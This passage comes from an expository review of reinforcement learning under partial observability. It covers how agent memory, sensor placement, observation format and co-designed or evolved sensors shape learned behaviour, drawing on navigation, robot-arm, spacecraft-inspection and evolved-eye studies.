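In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested how much an agent can learn in this indirect way. They trained agents to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had no camera or touch sensor. Its observation gave the goal's location and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. The agent's policy was a recurrent network, and it was rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it.

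After about two billion training steps in 483 scenes, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses they had never encountered. Their path efficiency was 62.9 out of 100. This measure divides the length of the shortest path by that of the path taken, and counts a failed attempt as zero. An agent with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded in 94.0% of attempts, with an efficiency of 83.0.

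| Agent | Success (%) | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No camera, with memory | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Depth camera | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| Wall-following rule that is told which way to turn | 100 | 46.0 |

The rule in the last row heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. Wijmans and colleagues told the rule at each wall whether left or right was better, which they did not tell the trained agent, and the trained agent still took shorter paths.

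With memory, the agent without a camera succeeded almost as often as one with a camera, but less efficiently. Its history includes the walls it has already run into but nothing about the room ahead, so it has to take extra steps to find out what a camera would show at once.

Without memory, success fell to nearly 0%. If an agent drives straight into a wall and doesn't move, it receives the same position and heading again, so a memoryless policy has no basis for choosing a different action. Wijmans and colleagues obtained this figure by cutting off the memory of a network that had trained with it. This exaggerates the loss, because networks trained with a limited memory did better than networks cut to the same limit afterwards. Even so, networks trained with a memory of 256 steps, the longest limit the team could practically train, did not match those with unlimited memory. The original agent's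 performance kept improving until it could use about 1,000 past steps, during which it travelled 89 metres on average.

The agents spent most of their time close to walls, although the reward favoured short paths. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that they did so because they could find obstacles only by bumping into them and because every house was unfamiliar. To test the second explanation, they trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, so that a given position reading always meant the same spot. These agents learned nearly the shortest paths and did not follow walls. They succeeded in 100% of attempts in that house and 0% in new ones. The sensor was the same, but its current reading was now enough to identify the state, so memory could add no further information about it.

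Wijmans and colleagues also examined what the original agents stored in memory. Using only the network's memory, a linear classifier could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in memory were enough for 96% accuracy. The agent had no collision sensor, but it could infer a collision when a forward command was followed by an unusual change in position.

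In another experiment, they copied an agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second agent, which then made the same trip from the beginning. The second agent had no camera either, yet its path efficiency was 85.0. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through space that the first agent had never entered. The memory worked equally well for the trip back. The copied memory doesn't account for all of the improvement over 62.9, because the experiment left out trips that the first agent failed and the second agent had its own training. In a fairer comparison, with second agents that started with an empty memory, the copied memory raised path efficiency by about 13 points. Memories from an untrained network that followed the same path were no better than empty ones, so the first agent had learned what to store.

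A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from the stored numbers. The drawn plan's overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the separate network used an untrained network's memory. For agents with a depth camera, trained memories did slightly worse than an untrained network's on this measure and better on another. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents with a poor sensor may have had to build a map because simpler strategies failed. They did not test noisy movement or noisy position readings. A real robot would have both, so errors in its position estimates, and in a map built from those estimates, would accumulate over 89 metres.

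### Which histories an agent has to keep apart

A belief is sufficient for acting well, but this does not imply that every capable agent must store something like one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent's memory must distinguish certain histories if the agent does well enough on a range of predictions.

The proof uses bets on future observations. Each test specifies a fixed sequence of actions and an event that might appear in the observations that follow. Before the actions are carried out, the agent bets on whether the event will appear, and it succeeds if the bet is right. Its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate. If the best agent succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 45% of the time, the second has a regret of 0.5.

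Take two histories that end in the same observation. After one, the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, and after the other, at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$. (Here $\gamma$ is a margin of confidence and not the discount factor.) If the agent's memory is identical after both histories, it bets yes with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It therefore bets wrongly with probability $1 - q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second, which add up to 1 whatever $q$ is. Nayebi shows that each unit of wrong betting costs a regret of at least $4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$. If a fraction $m$ of all the pairs and tests in the evaluation are of this kind, with the two histories merged in memory, then

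$$\text{average regret} \;\ge\; m \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}.$$

Suppose the event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after the other, so $\gamma = 0.4$. An agent that distinguishes the two histories wins 90% of its bets. If it treats them as the same, it wins only 50% on average, which is a regret of 0.44. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, failing to distinguish the histories in all of them adds at least 0.044 to the agent's average regret. An agent with a lower average regret must therefore distinguish the histories in at least some of these cases.

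The theorem holds for random policies and does not require the agent to be optimal, but it applies only to distinctions that the evaluation tests. An agent can merge two histories without increasing its regret if no bet depends on the difference. An agent can also have low regret without having worked out the true hidden state, because different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations. Even perfect yes-or-no bets may not reveal the agent's probabilities, since it would bet yes at either 70% or 90%. Nayebi shows that bets against a range of known odds would reveal them.

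### How little memory is enough?

Conversely, an engineer might ask how much of the history an agent can throw away. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, call a system minimal sufficient if removing anything from it would make its tasks unsolvable. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*.

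Memory can be described as a rule that gives a label to every history of actions and observations. The rule is sufficient if the current label, the latest action and the new observation always determine the next label, so the agent never needs to revisit the full history. The rule must also give different labels to histories that the agent has to tell apart for its task. The smallest memory is the coarsest labelling that meets both conditions.

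One of their examples is a ring-shaped track divided into regions, each with a red gate at one end and a green gate at the other. An observer receives only the colour of each gate that a robot crosses and has to work out whether the robot has kept going in the same direction. If the colours alternate, the robot has not turned back, because turning back would make it cross the same gate twice in a row.

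Four labels are enough to summarise a history of any length: no gate yet, last gate red, last gate green, and turned back. Two labels, "same direction so far" and "turned back", would be too few because the observer also has to remember the last colour. For example, the histories "red, green" and "red, green, red" would both be labelled "same direction so far", but a green gate next would mean that the robot has turned back only in the first case. Sakcak and colleagues prove that merging any of the four labels would break one of the conditions.

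Controlling the robot takes less memory than tracking its movements. If the robot can choose between a motion that crosses only green gates and one that crosses only red gates, it can keep going round by alternating the two. This policy never turns back, so it needs no label for having done so. After the first gate, the robot only has to remember the colour of the last gate it crossed to choose its next motion.

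The amount of memory an agent needs also depends on its goal. In another of their examples, a robot starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor of unknown dimensions, and its sensor reports only whether a wall blocked its last move. It can reach the far end by going right until it is blocked and then up until it is blocked, which only requires remembering whether it has reached the corner. To know its position, it would also have to count its steps. A full belief state would track the position in both cases, so an agent can often act optimally while remembering much less than a full belief state contains.

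### Why the best policy with memory is hard to find

Memory raises the limit on what an agent can achieve, but it also makes the best policy harder to compute. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given level of reward. Discounting makes approximate answers possible because rewards far in the future hardly count.

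Part of the difficulty is the size of the belief. Twenty hidden yes-or-no facts have 2²⁰ possible combinations, so a belief about them consists of about a million probabilities. Learning by trial and error adds a further difficulty. For example, a lock with four buttons might open only after the right sequence of ten presses, with no sign of progress before then. Even with a good memory, an agent may have to try all of the roughly one million sequences.

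An agent's belief is easier to track under certain conditions. In RockSample, a standard test problem that Tao and colleagues include in their benchmark, a robot uses a noisy sensor to find out which of up to 15 rocks are valuable. With 15 rocks there are 32,768 possible combinations, but if the rocks are independent and each reading concerns only one rock, the belief reduces to 15 separate probabilities. If a system is linear and all its noise is Gaussian, the belief is always a Gaussian distribution, so the agent only has to track its mean and covariance, which it can do with a Kalman filter.

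Observations can also be informative enough that a policy can ignore the distant past. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in 2022 that if any two different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations, a policy that uses only a short window of recent history is close to optimal. An algorithm can then find a good policy in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. By contrast, the agents without a camera got the same position readings whatever lay in the next room, which fits with their use of about 1,000 past steps.

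### A good policy that training does not reach

These results concern the best policy that exists. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analysed a case in which the network can represent a good policy, but a standard learning method moves away from it.

The problem is like keeping a boat next to a buoy in a changing current. The agent measures the boat's distance from the buoy, $v$, but not the current, $z$, and chooses a thrust, $u$. The boat's speed is $z + u$, and the penalty at each moment is $v^2 + u^2$, so both drifting and thrusting are penalized. An agent that remembered its past readings and thrusts could nearly work out the current, because the change in position since the last reading, minus the effect of the thrust, gives the current's average over that interval.

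A memoryless policy here sets thrust to $u = -kv$, so its only parameter is the gain $k$. The best gain is 1.65. Its cost is 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's, so adding memory can reduce the cost by at most a tenth. Gözel then worked out where an actor-critic method would move the gain. The critic estimates future cost from the observation, and the actor, which is the policy, changes in the direction that lowers this estimate. The average update becomes zero only at a gain of 24.8, where the cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy.

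The cause is an error in the critic. Its estimate of future cost is a constant plus $\theta v^2$, where $\theta$ measures how sharply the cost rises with distance from the buoy. This is the correct form for the problem. The critic learns with TD(0), so it relies on its own estimate for the next observation, and the result settles at

$$\theta = \frac{h\,(1 + k^2)}{1 - \beta\rho^2},$$

where $h = 0.05$ is the time between readings, $\beta = 0.9975$ is the discount per step and $\rho$ is the correlation between one reading of $v$ and the next. If the current at each step had nothing to do with the boat's position, the best gain would give a correlation of about 0.92 and the formula would give $\theta \approx 1.2$. But the current persists, and in the long run it pushes the boat out as fast as the thrust brings it back. The correlation is therefore about 0.9957, which makes the denominator very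 small, and $\theta$ comes out at 16.7 when the true value is 1.11. The critic has no input for the current, so it attributes the persistence to the boat's position. The actor then raises the gain to avoid distances that appear to be extremely costly.

The critic can fix most of this by adding up the observed costs of many steps, instead of just one, before using its own estimate. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how many steps.

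| $\lambda$ | Gain where the average update is zero | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.79 | 0.2964 |
| 0.984 | 8.61 | 0.2699 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.2198 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.65 | 0.2196 |

Most of the improvement happens between $\lambda = 0.98$ and $\lambda = 0.99$. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on how long the lookahead is relative to the time over which the current changes. In Gözel's calculations, the excess cost had halved once the lookahead was about 2 to 3.5 times that time. A $\lambda$ that is safe in one environment can therefore be harmful in another. A critic that received the current as an input would not have this bias.

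Gözel also trained neural networks on the problem with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with five runs of ten million steps for each setting. One group received only the current position and the other received the last 32. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the median costs were 0.3175 without the history and 0.3165 with it. At $\lambda = 0.99$ they were 0.2338 and 0.2265. No run with either input did better than the best memoryless policy, so the networks with a history did not obtain the 10% that memory could have provided. (The history contained past positions but not past thrusts, and random exploration in the thrusts would have blurred any estimate of the current during training.)

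This is one small problem, chosen because it can be solved exactly. The 35% figure describes where the average update is zero, and Gözel does not prove that training ends up there. All six runs that started at the best gain moved away from it, but after 1.2 million steps they had only reached a gain of about 4.8. An earlier implementation did show a benefit from the 32 past positions. Gözel did not test recurrent networks, and the recurrent agents of Wijmans and colleagues clearly did use their memory. The broader lesson from Gözel's analysis is that a shortfall under partial observability need not come from missing information, and that adding a history to the input may not remove it. In imitation learning, a history can even do harm if the policy learns to copy its own past actions.

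### Testing whether memory helps

Tao and colleagues test whether memory is worth adding by comparing agents that receive different amounts of information but are otherwise as similar as possible. If an agent with more state information does better than one with only the current observation, they call the task memory-improvable. If the two perform equally well, either the missing information does not matter or something else is limiting both agents.

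The comparison must use only information that memory could supply. In the game Battleship, a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. The poorest observation shows only whether the last shot hit. A richer one shows every hit and miss so far, and the full state also shows the ships. An agent with perfect memory can reconstruct the grid of hits and misses, but not the positions of ships it hasn't found. Comparing it with an agent that sees the ships would make its memory look worse than it is. For their version of the game, Tao and colleagues therefore used the score of an optimal belief-based policy as the upper reference.

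A good score from a network with memory does not alone prove that memory made up for a poor sensor. In several simulated walking tasks, recurrent networks with some variables hidden did better than memoryless networks that received every variable. Memory cannot provide more information than the full state, so the recurrent networks must have had some other advantage, such as being easier to train. Network width and the number of parallel simulations also changed the results considerably.

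Tao and colleagues fixed these settings for each task and built a benchmark, POBAX, from the tasks that passed the test. They ran three learning methods with memory, two based on recurrent networks and one on a transformer, with 30 training runs for each. All three did better than the agent with only the current observation and worse than the agent with more information, so memory closed only part of the gap. They left one maze out of the benchmark because its goal was too hard to find. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no reward however good its memory is, so its score can't be used to measure the effect of memory.

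## How does the design of a sensor change the behaviour that is learned?

Memory can only combine what the sensor delivers. If that isn't enough information for the task, an engineer can move the sensor, change the form of its readings, or add or remove channels. An algorithm can also choose the sensor's design while the policy trains. Any of these changes can cause the policy to learn a different strategy, even if a good policy was already possible with the old sensor.

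### A camera on the wrist or in the room

Hsu and colleagues compared the wrist camera on their simulated robot arm with the fixed camera. Suppose the table, cube and gripper all move up by 10 centimetres. All three appear in new places in the fixed camera's image. The wrist camera moves up with the gripper, so the cube stays at the same distance and angle from it, and its image hardly changes.

Let $T$ stand for the change to the state and $O_h$ for the wrist camera's observation function. If the image is the same before and after, so that $O_h(T(s)) = O_h(s)$, then for every action

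$$\pi(a \mid O_h(T(s))) = \pi(a \mid O_h(s)).$$

A camera mounted on the robot's hand gives the policy the same observations at a new table height, so the policy acts the same way, even if every table in training had the same height. Hsu and colleagues call this property invariance. Identical observations also stop a policy from distinguishing aliased states, but here both states call for the same action, so the policy doesn't need to distinguish them. A policy with a fixed camera has to learn that two different images call for the same movement, and training with a single table height gives it no examples of this.

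The invariance was only partial in the experiments. Both policies also received the gripper's position relative to the robot's base, which changes with the table's height, and the wrist camera still showed the table's surface.

Hsu and colleagues tested three kinds of change. They moved the table up or down by 5 or 10 centimetres. They replaced the red, green and blue objects that lay on the table in training with three objects of a single colour, sometimes brown, white or black. They trained with five table textures and tested with twenty others.

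They trained one pair of policies with DAgger, an imitation method. The policy acts, an expert supplies the correct action for every state it reached, and the next version trains on all the examples collected so far. Unlike behavioural cloning, this shows the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. They trained another pair with DrQ, a reinforcement learning algorithm that randomly shifts the images during training.

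| Training method | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 92.2% | 64.4% |
| DrQ | 94.7% | 46.6% |

These success rates are averages under the changed conditions. They use only the three best results from each training run, so they overstate performance with both cameras. With DAgger, the two policies succeeded about equally often under the training conditions, so the gap comes from how well their strategies transferred to the changed conditions. With DrQ, part of the gap comes from training itself. When other objects lay on the table, the fixed-camera policy had hardly begun to succeed by the time the wrist-camera policy had finished learning.

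The size of the wrist camera's advantage depended on what changed. With DAgger, it had no advantage in some of the tests with other objects. Training had included red, green and blue objects, and both policies learned to ignore those colours. Hsu and colleagues think this probably helped with white objects too, because a digital image represents white as the sum of all three. With DrQ, new textures hurt the fixed camera less than the other changes did. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the random image shifts. Without those shifts, training did not converge with either camera, even with far more practice.

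On the real robot, both policies succeeded 85% of the time in training conditions. Across ten changed conditions, the wrist camera's policy averaged 52% and the fixed camera's 20%. The averages were 70% and 26% for new table heights, 52% and 23% for unfamiliar objects, and 28% and 8% for patterned table coverings. This order fits the invariance argument, because raising the table barely alters the wrist camera's image, while a new pattern appears in it directly. Each condition had only 20 attempts, so some individual comparisons mean little. On one floral covering, for example, the wrist camera's policy succeeded twice and the fixed camera's once.

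### When the wrist view is too narrow

A wrist camera can't help a policy respond to something outside the camera's view. Hsu and colleagues built a simulated task in which the gripper has to reach a green marker that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The gripper starts at the marker's height and can't move up or down, so the marker starts outside the wrist camera's view whichever side it is on. The two states produce the same image but require opposite movements, as in the two-door room.

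In a related task, a peg was hidden in the same way, but the gripper could move vertically. Because the wrist camera had a narrow view, some policies with only that camera eventually learned to "zoom out", moving it to see more of the scene before reaching for the peg.

The obvious remedy is to use both cameras. Hsu and colleagues tried this on the two hard tasks and four easier ones, such as pressing a button or pushing a ball into a goal. They trained with the objects in one range of positions and tested with them in a surrounding range not used in training.

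| Cameras | Average success in new positions |
|---|---|
| Fixed only | 55.6% |
| Wrist only | 69.6% |
| Both | 67.4% |
| Both, with a bottleneck on the fixed camera | 84.4% |
| Both, with a bottleneck on each | 51.8% |

The average for both cameras combines two opposite effects. On the two hard tasks, using both cameras was much better than using either alone. On the other four, the policy did worse in new positions with both cameras than with the wrist camera alone, and the difference was clear on two of them. With the fixed camera added, the policy could rely on features of its view that were useful only for the training positions.

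The bottleneck limits how much information from the fixed camera reaches the policy. Normally a network turns each image into a definite list of numbers, $z$. With the bottleneck, it instead produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number and draws the value at random. Training then minimises

$$\text{critic's prediction error} \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid o) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

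The second term is the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard Gaussian, weighted by $\beta$. For one number the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero if the network produces $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, in which case $z$ carries no information. A precise value such as $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a divergence of 3.8. The network therefore keeps a detail from the fixed camera only if that detail reduces the critic's error enough to outweigh the penalty.

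The bottleneck can only remove information, so it cannot raise the best performance a policy could achieve. It improved results by changing which of the available strategies training found. Applying it to the wrist camera as well was harmful, so the benefit depended on which information it restricted. Training also took slightly longer with the bottleneck. Hsu and colleagues suggest this may be because the policy was no longer learning shortcuts, which are often quicker to learn.

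However, $\beta$ was chosen using a sample of the new object positions. The agents without a bottleneck had no such setting to adjust, so the comparison somewhat favours the bottleneck. An engineer who doesn't know how conditions will change would have to choose $\beta$ without such a sample.

### The same information in a different form

Two sensors can also provide the same information in different forms. Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026), in *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, trained a six-jointed robot arm to reach a target. The policy's actions set the gripper's velocity in Cartesian coordinates (along the x, y and z axes). One version of the policy received nine numbers based on the arm's joints, and the other received nine numbers in Cartesian coordinates. In theory, both sets contain the same information. The Cartesian version had a success rate more than 60 percentage points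 higher and also worked on the physical arm without further training.

A flat arm with two joints illustrates the difficulty. If its links are 40 and 30 centimetres long and its joint angles are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the gripper is at

$$x = 40\cos\theta_1 + 30\cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2), \qquad y = 40\sin\theta_1 + 30\sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2).$$

When the joint angles are 30 and 60 degrees, the gripper is at (34.6, 50). If the target is at (44.6, 50), the gripper should move along the x-axis. A policy that observes Cartesian positions can find this direction by subtracting the gripper's position from the target's. A policy that observes joint angles first has to learn to approximate the sines and cosines that convert angles to positions. Until the approximation is good, many of its movements go the wrong way and earn little reward.

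Bhat and colleagues conclude that the observations should take the same form as the actions and the reward. Their evidence comes from a single reaching task with one arm and one learning algorithm, PPO. Other experiments suggest that the form matters much less when converting from one form to the other is simple.

In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) trained simulated spacecraft to fly around another spacecraft and inspect it. One version of the observation gave the agent's position relative to the other spacecraft, while another gave everything relative to the agent. The agents inspected every point in 71% of episodes with the first and 74% with the second. The agent-centred version had a small early lead that disappeared by two million training steps. Hamilton and colleagues point out that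 the conversion between the two is linear (for positions and velocities, it only reverses the signs), so a network learns it quickly. They expect the choice to matter more for a spacecraft that also has to control its rotation.

*Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) found no notable difference between joint-based and Cartesian observations for simulated walking robots. This need not contradict Bhat and colleagues' result, because these robots move in a vertical plane and their Cartesian observations included the angle of every body part. A knee angle is therefore the thigh's angle minus the shin's. The robots also act by applying torque at their joints and don't have to reach a particular point in space. Whether a format is convenient depends on which calculation the policy needs to choose its actions.

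### A sensor that made inspection worse

Hamilton and colleagues also tested which sensors the spacecraft needed. The spacecraft being inspected was a sphere with 99 points on its surface. A point counted as inspected once the agent had it in view while it was sunlit. The agent always received its own position and velocity, and it could have up to three more sensors. One gave the number of points inspected so far, another the direction of the Sun, and the third the direction of a cluster of uninspected points.

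The study trained ten agents for each combination of sensors and reference frame, 110 in total, for five million steps each. The table shows the average of the middle half of the results for each combination of sensors. Fuel use is the total change in velocity that the thrusters produced.

| Added sensors | Total reward | Episodes with all 99 points inspected | Fuel use (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 83% | 13.6 |
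| Count | 3.26 | 4% | 56.3 |
| Sun | 7.55 | 16% | 8.2 |
| Uninspected points | 8.21 | 58% | 9.5 |
| Count and Sun | 3.22 | 0% | 52.8 |
| Count and uninspected points | 8.70 | 28% | 4.8 |
| Sun and uninspected points | 9.32 | 71% | 3.2 |
| All three | 8.98 | 48% | 5.2 |

Agents with no added sensors completed the inspection most often, although they had no information about the Sun or their own progress. Their episodes lasted about 606 steps, and the Sun appears to circle the sphere once in about 611 steps. If an agent keeps flying round for that long, sunlight has time to reach every side, so the agent doesn't have to observe which side is lit, just as Hao's arm could go round the pillars without observing them.

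Agents with the Sun and uninspected-points sensors finished in about 342 steps and used less than a quarter as much fuel as the agents without sensors. They also flew similar paths from one training run to the next, moving outwards and then circling clockwise, whereas the agents without sensors learned quite different routes. The extra information allowed a better strategy and made it easier to find consistently.

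Agents that finished the inspection less often could score higher because the last point was worth no more than any other. Each point inspected earned 0.1, and in the final evaluation each metre per second of fuel use subtracted 0.1. An agent that would need more than one metre per second to reach the last point therefore scored higher by leaving it uninspected. The ranking of the sensors depends on whether the operator values a complete inspection or a high reward.

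Adding the count sensor lowered both the reward and the number of completed inspections in every combination except one. When it was added to the uninspected-points sensor, the reward rose, although agents still completed fewer inspections. With the count alone, agents used about 0.2 metres per second of fuel per step, out of a maximum of 0.25. The training schedule may account for some of this fuel use. The fuel penalty started very low and increased only while agents were inspecting more than 90% of the points, so agents that learned slowly also had less reason to save fuel. But the schedule doesn't explain why adding a correct and relevant number slowed learning, and Hamilton and colleagues did not identify the cause.

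### Searching for useful channels

An engineer can't predict from a sensor's description whether it will help, so Kim and Ha developed a method to search for useful sensors. It starts with the readings that a real robot's motors and motion sensor would provide. It then adds a group of related channels, such as the body's velocity, trains a new policy for 200,000 steps, and keeps the group if the policy gets more reward.

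The method also removes channels that aren't needed. It trains a policy while randomly blanking some of the inputs, so that the policy doesn't depend too heavily on any one. It then replaces one channel at a time with random values from that channel's normal range, keeping the channel if the policy's score falls and discarding it otherwise.

Kim and Ha added horizontal position to the observations of a simulated one-legged hopper. The hopper should move the same way everywhere along the track, and including its position slowed learning considerably. One plausible reason is that the hopper travels further as it improves, so its network keeps receiving new positions as input.

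The test's result depended on how often training blanked the inputs. With 10% blanking, randomising the horizontal position raised the policy's score from 1,051 to 1,451, so the test correctly identified the position as harmful. With 1% blanking, randomising it reduced the score from 2,685 to 983, which made the position look essential. The second policy had come to rely on the position, although a policy trained without it would have learned faster. Removing an input from a trained policy therefore shows whether that policy uses the input, but not whether it would have been better to train without it.

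Some irrelevant channels, namely a clock, a frame counter and even random numbers, had no noticeable effect on the hopper's learning. Kim and Ha suspect that an irrelevant channel does harm only if it is misleading, meaning that it dominates early learning but is irrelevant over longer periods. The spacecraft's count of inspected points could be such a channel, but neither study tested that.

In ten searches per robot, the method nearly always added body velocity for the hopper and the two-legged walker. It never added foot-contact sensors for the hopper, although engineers who design walking controllers by hand often consider them essential. The search matched or beat the standard observations on three tasks but failed on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that did better with a small set of inputs. It also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate needs its own training run.

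### Choosing the sensor and the policy together

Atanov, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras*, avoided separate training runs by learning the design and the behaviour at the same time. Each simulated photoreceptor averaged all the light from its field of view into three numbers, for red, green and blue. Some agents had between two and eight single photoreceptors, and others had small grids of them. A photoreceptor pointed at a plain ceiling gives almost the same reading in every room, while the reading from one pointed at the floor ahead may change as the agent approaches a wall.

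Seven numbers describe the design of each sensor: three for its position on the agent's body, three for its orientation and one for the width of its field of view. Call the full list $\theta$ and the policy's weights $w$. The ideal method would train a policy to completion for every $\theta$ and keep the best design, which would take far too long. Atanov and colleagues instead treated the design as the agent's first action:

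1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a design $\theta$ from a Gaussian distribution.
2. The policy acts for the whole episode with that design. It receives $\theta$ as an input, because the same reading means different things from a sensor on the left and one on the right.
3. PPO uses the episode's reward to update both the policy and the Gaussian distribution. If a slightly lower sensor led to a higher return than expected, the average position moves down.

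After training, the mean of the distribution is the final design. The policy only has to work with designs close to the current one, which is much easier than working with every possible design.

The method improved 82.5% of the random designs it started from. It makes small changes, though, so it can get stuck. With two photoreceptors on a simulated walking robot, two starting designs led to final rewards of 375 and 562 out of a possible 1,000. Short training can also explain part of a low score. With four photoreceptors, longer training raised the reward from 605 to 930 with the same sensors.

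On most of the six simulated movement tasks, agents with a few photoreceptors performed nearly as well as agents with a camera. In simulated copies of real buildings, agents with 32 or more photoreceptors did about as well as an agent with a 16,384-pixel camera and the same small network. An agent with a camera and a larger network did better than both. Agents with badly placed photoreceptors sometimes did hardly better than agents with no vision.

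The navigation results also show why comparing a sensor with a camera can be misleading. In the point task, the agent received the coordinates of its destination, and the score was path efficiency. In the target task, it had to find a green ball, and the score was its success rate. In both tasks, it always received its own position and heading.

| Agent | Point task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| No vision | 0.445 | 0.119 |
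| Camera in the simulator's default position | 0.447 | 0.363 |
| Camera in an optimised position | 0.518 | 0.405 |

In the point task, agents with the default camera did no better than agents without a camera, so matching their performance does not show that a photoreceptor agent can see much. Wijmans and colleagues had already shown that blind agents can do well on this kind of task by using position readings and learning to follow walls. The target task is a better test of vision because an agent without it rarely finds the ball.

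Atanov and colleagues also asked people to design sensors, collecting eight designs for the target task and six for the walking robot. The best of these performed about as well as the computed designs, but the quality of people's designs varied widely, so one person's intuition isn't a reliable guide. A physical robot with 64 photoreceptors and no position readings reached a ball in an unfamiliar room after training only in simulation.

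Majumdar and Pacelli's upper limit on performance can rule out a sensor before a policy is trained for it, if another sensor already performs above that limit. But *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin, 2026) shows that designing for a high upper limit before training can lead to the wrong sensor. One common measure is the value of perfect information, which is how much better someone who already knew the answer could do than the best plan fixed in advance.

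Suppose with sensor A a fixed plan earns 0.2, a policy that adapts to the readings earns 0.4, and someone who knew the answer would earn 1. With sensor B the figures are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The value of perfect information, which is the gain from knowing the answer over following the fixed plan, is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, but the adaptive policy that would run earns more with B. In a radar search problem, Keshvari and colleagues found that choosing the sensor by its value of perfect information reduced the value that an adaptive policy could obtain by a factor of 2.8.

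They instead improve the sensor in small steps and recompute the best policy each time. Let $V(c, \pi)$ be the expected reward with sensor design $c$ and policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the current design. A small change to the sensor can affect the reward directly, and it can also change which policy is best. The second effect vanishes to first order, because a tiny adjustment to a policy that is already optimal makes no difference to its reward. The slope of the best achievable reward is therefore

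$$\frac{dV^*}{dc} = \left.\frac{\partial V(c, \pi)}{\partial c}\right|_{\pi = \pi^*},$$

which the algorithm can calculate while holding the policy fixed. This requires the policy to be optimal for the current sensor. Keshvari and colleagues could compute such a policy exactly for small problems, but a neural network partway through training is not optimal, so a sensor that looks poor may only have a policy that has not caught up.

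### Evolving eyes and behaviour

Another approach is to train a new policy for each sensor design and select among the designs through simulated evolution. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study why animals have such different eyes. An outer loop varies the number of eyes, their placement and the number of photoreceptors in each. For each design, an inner loop trains a new network with PPO for up to a million steps. The design's fitness is the trained agent's average reward over six episodes, and the outer loop uses it to produce the next generation.

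The first generation was made up of random variations on an agent with a single eye containing one photoreceptor. Tiwary and colleagues ran evolution separately on two tasks. In the navigation task, agents had to move through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. In the detection task, they had to reach one of three spheres that looked alike except for the rotation of a fine surface pattern.

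After 50 generations, most agents in the maze had seven eyes spread around the body, with four photoreceptors each. The agents in the detection task had two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each. These results were consistent over five evolutionary runs for each task. An agent moving fast between walls benefits from knowing roughly where the walls are on several sides, while an agent that has to distinguish fine patterns needs detail in front.

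Some of the contrast came from the rules of the simulation. The maze was essentially flat, so Tiwary and colleagues let its agents add photoreceptors only along a horizontal row, which ruled out a 15 by 15 grid. But the agents could have concentrated their photoreceptors in two forward-facing eyes and did not, so the difference in placement is better evidence for the effect of the task.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the two forward-facing eyes and let evolution change only the size of the pupil. A wider pupil lets in more light but blurs the image, while a narrower one makes the image sharper but darker, so the constant noise in the image hides more detail. The eyes evolved towards pinholes, and their performance levelled off. After 30 generations, the researchers also let evolution change the shape of a piece of light-bending material in front of the pupil. Performance fell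 at first because the early shapes were random, but the material gradually evolved into a focusing lens. The lens kept the image sharp even with a wide pupil, and by generation 130 the agents could reliably find the right sphere.

Tiwary and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the sharpness of the eyes. A larger network made fewer errors, but the improvement stopped when the eyes were too blurry, as the data processing inequality would suggest. Giving the agent more past images partly made up for a small network, especially when the spheres were moving.

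All the agents also received a contact signal and their own previous action. They could solve the tasks without these inputs, but training converged nearly twice as fast with them. An observation can therefore be worth including even if it doesn't improve the final policy.

Under the simulation's rules, a change of task is enough to produce different eyes from the same starting point, but this doesn't establish why animals' eyes diverged. Real animals use their eyes for many tasks at once, and the simulated traits changed directly, without genes or growing bodies. The model also left out several things that probably make insects' compound eyes successful, such as how closely the units pack together and how the brain pools their signals.

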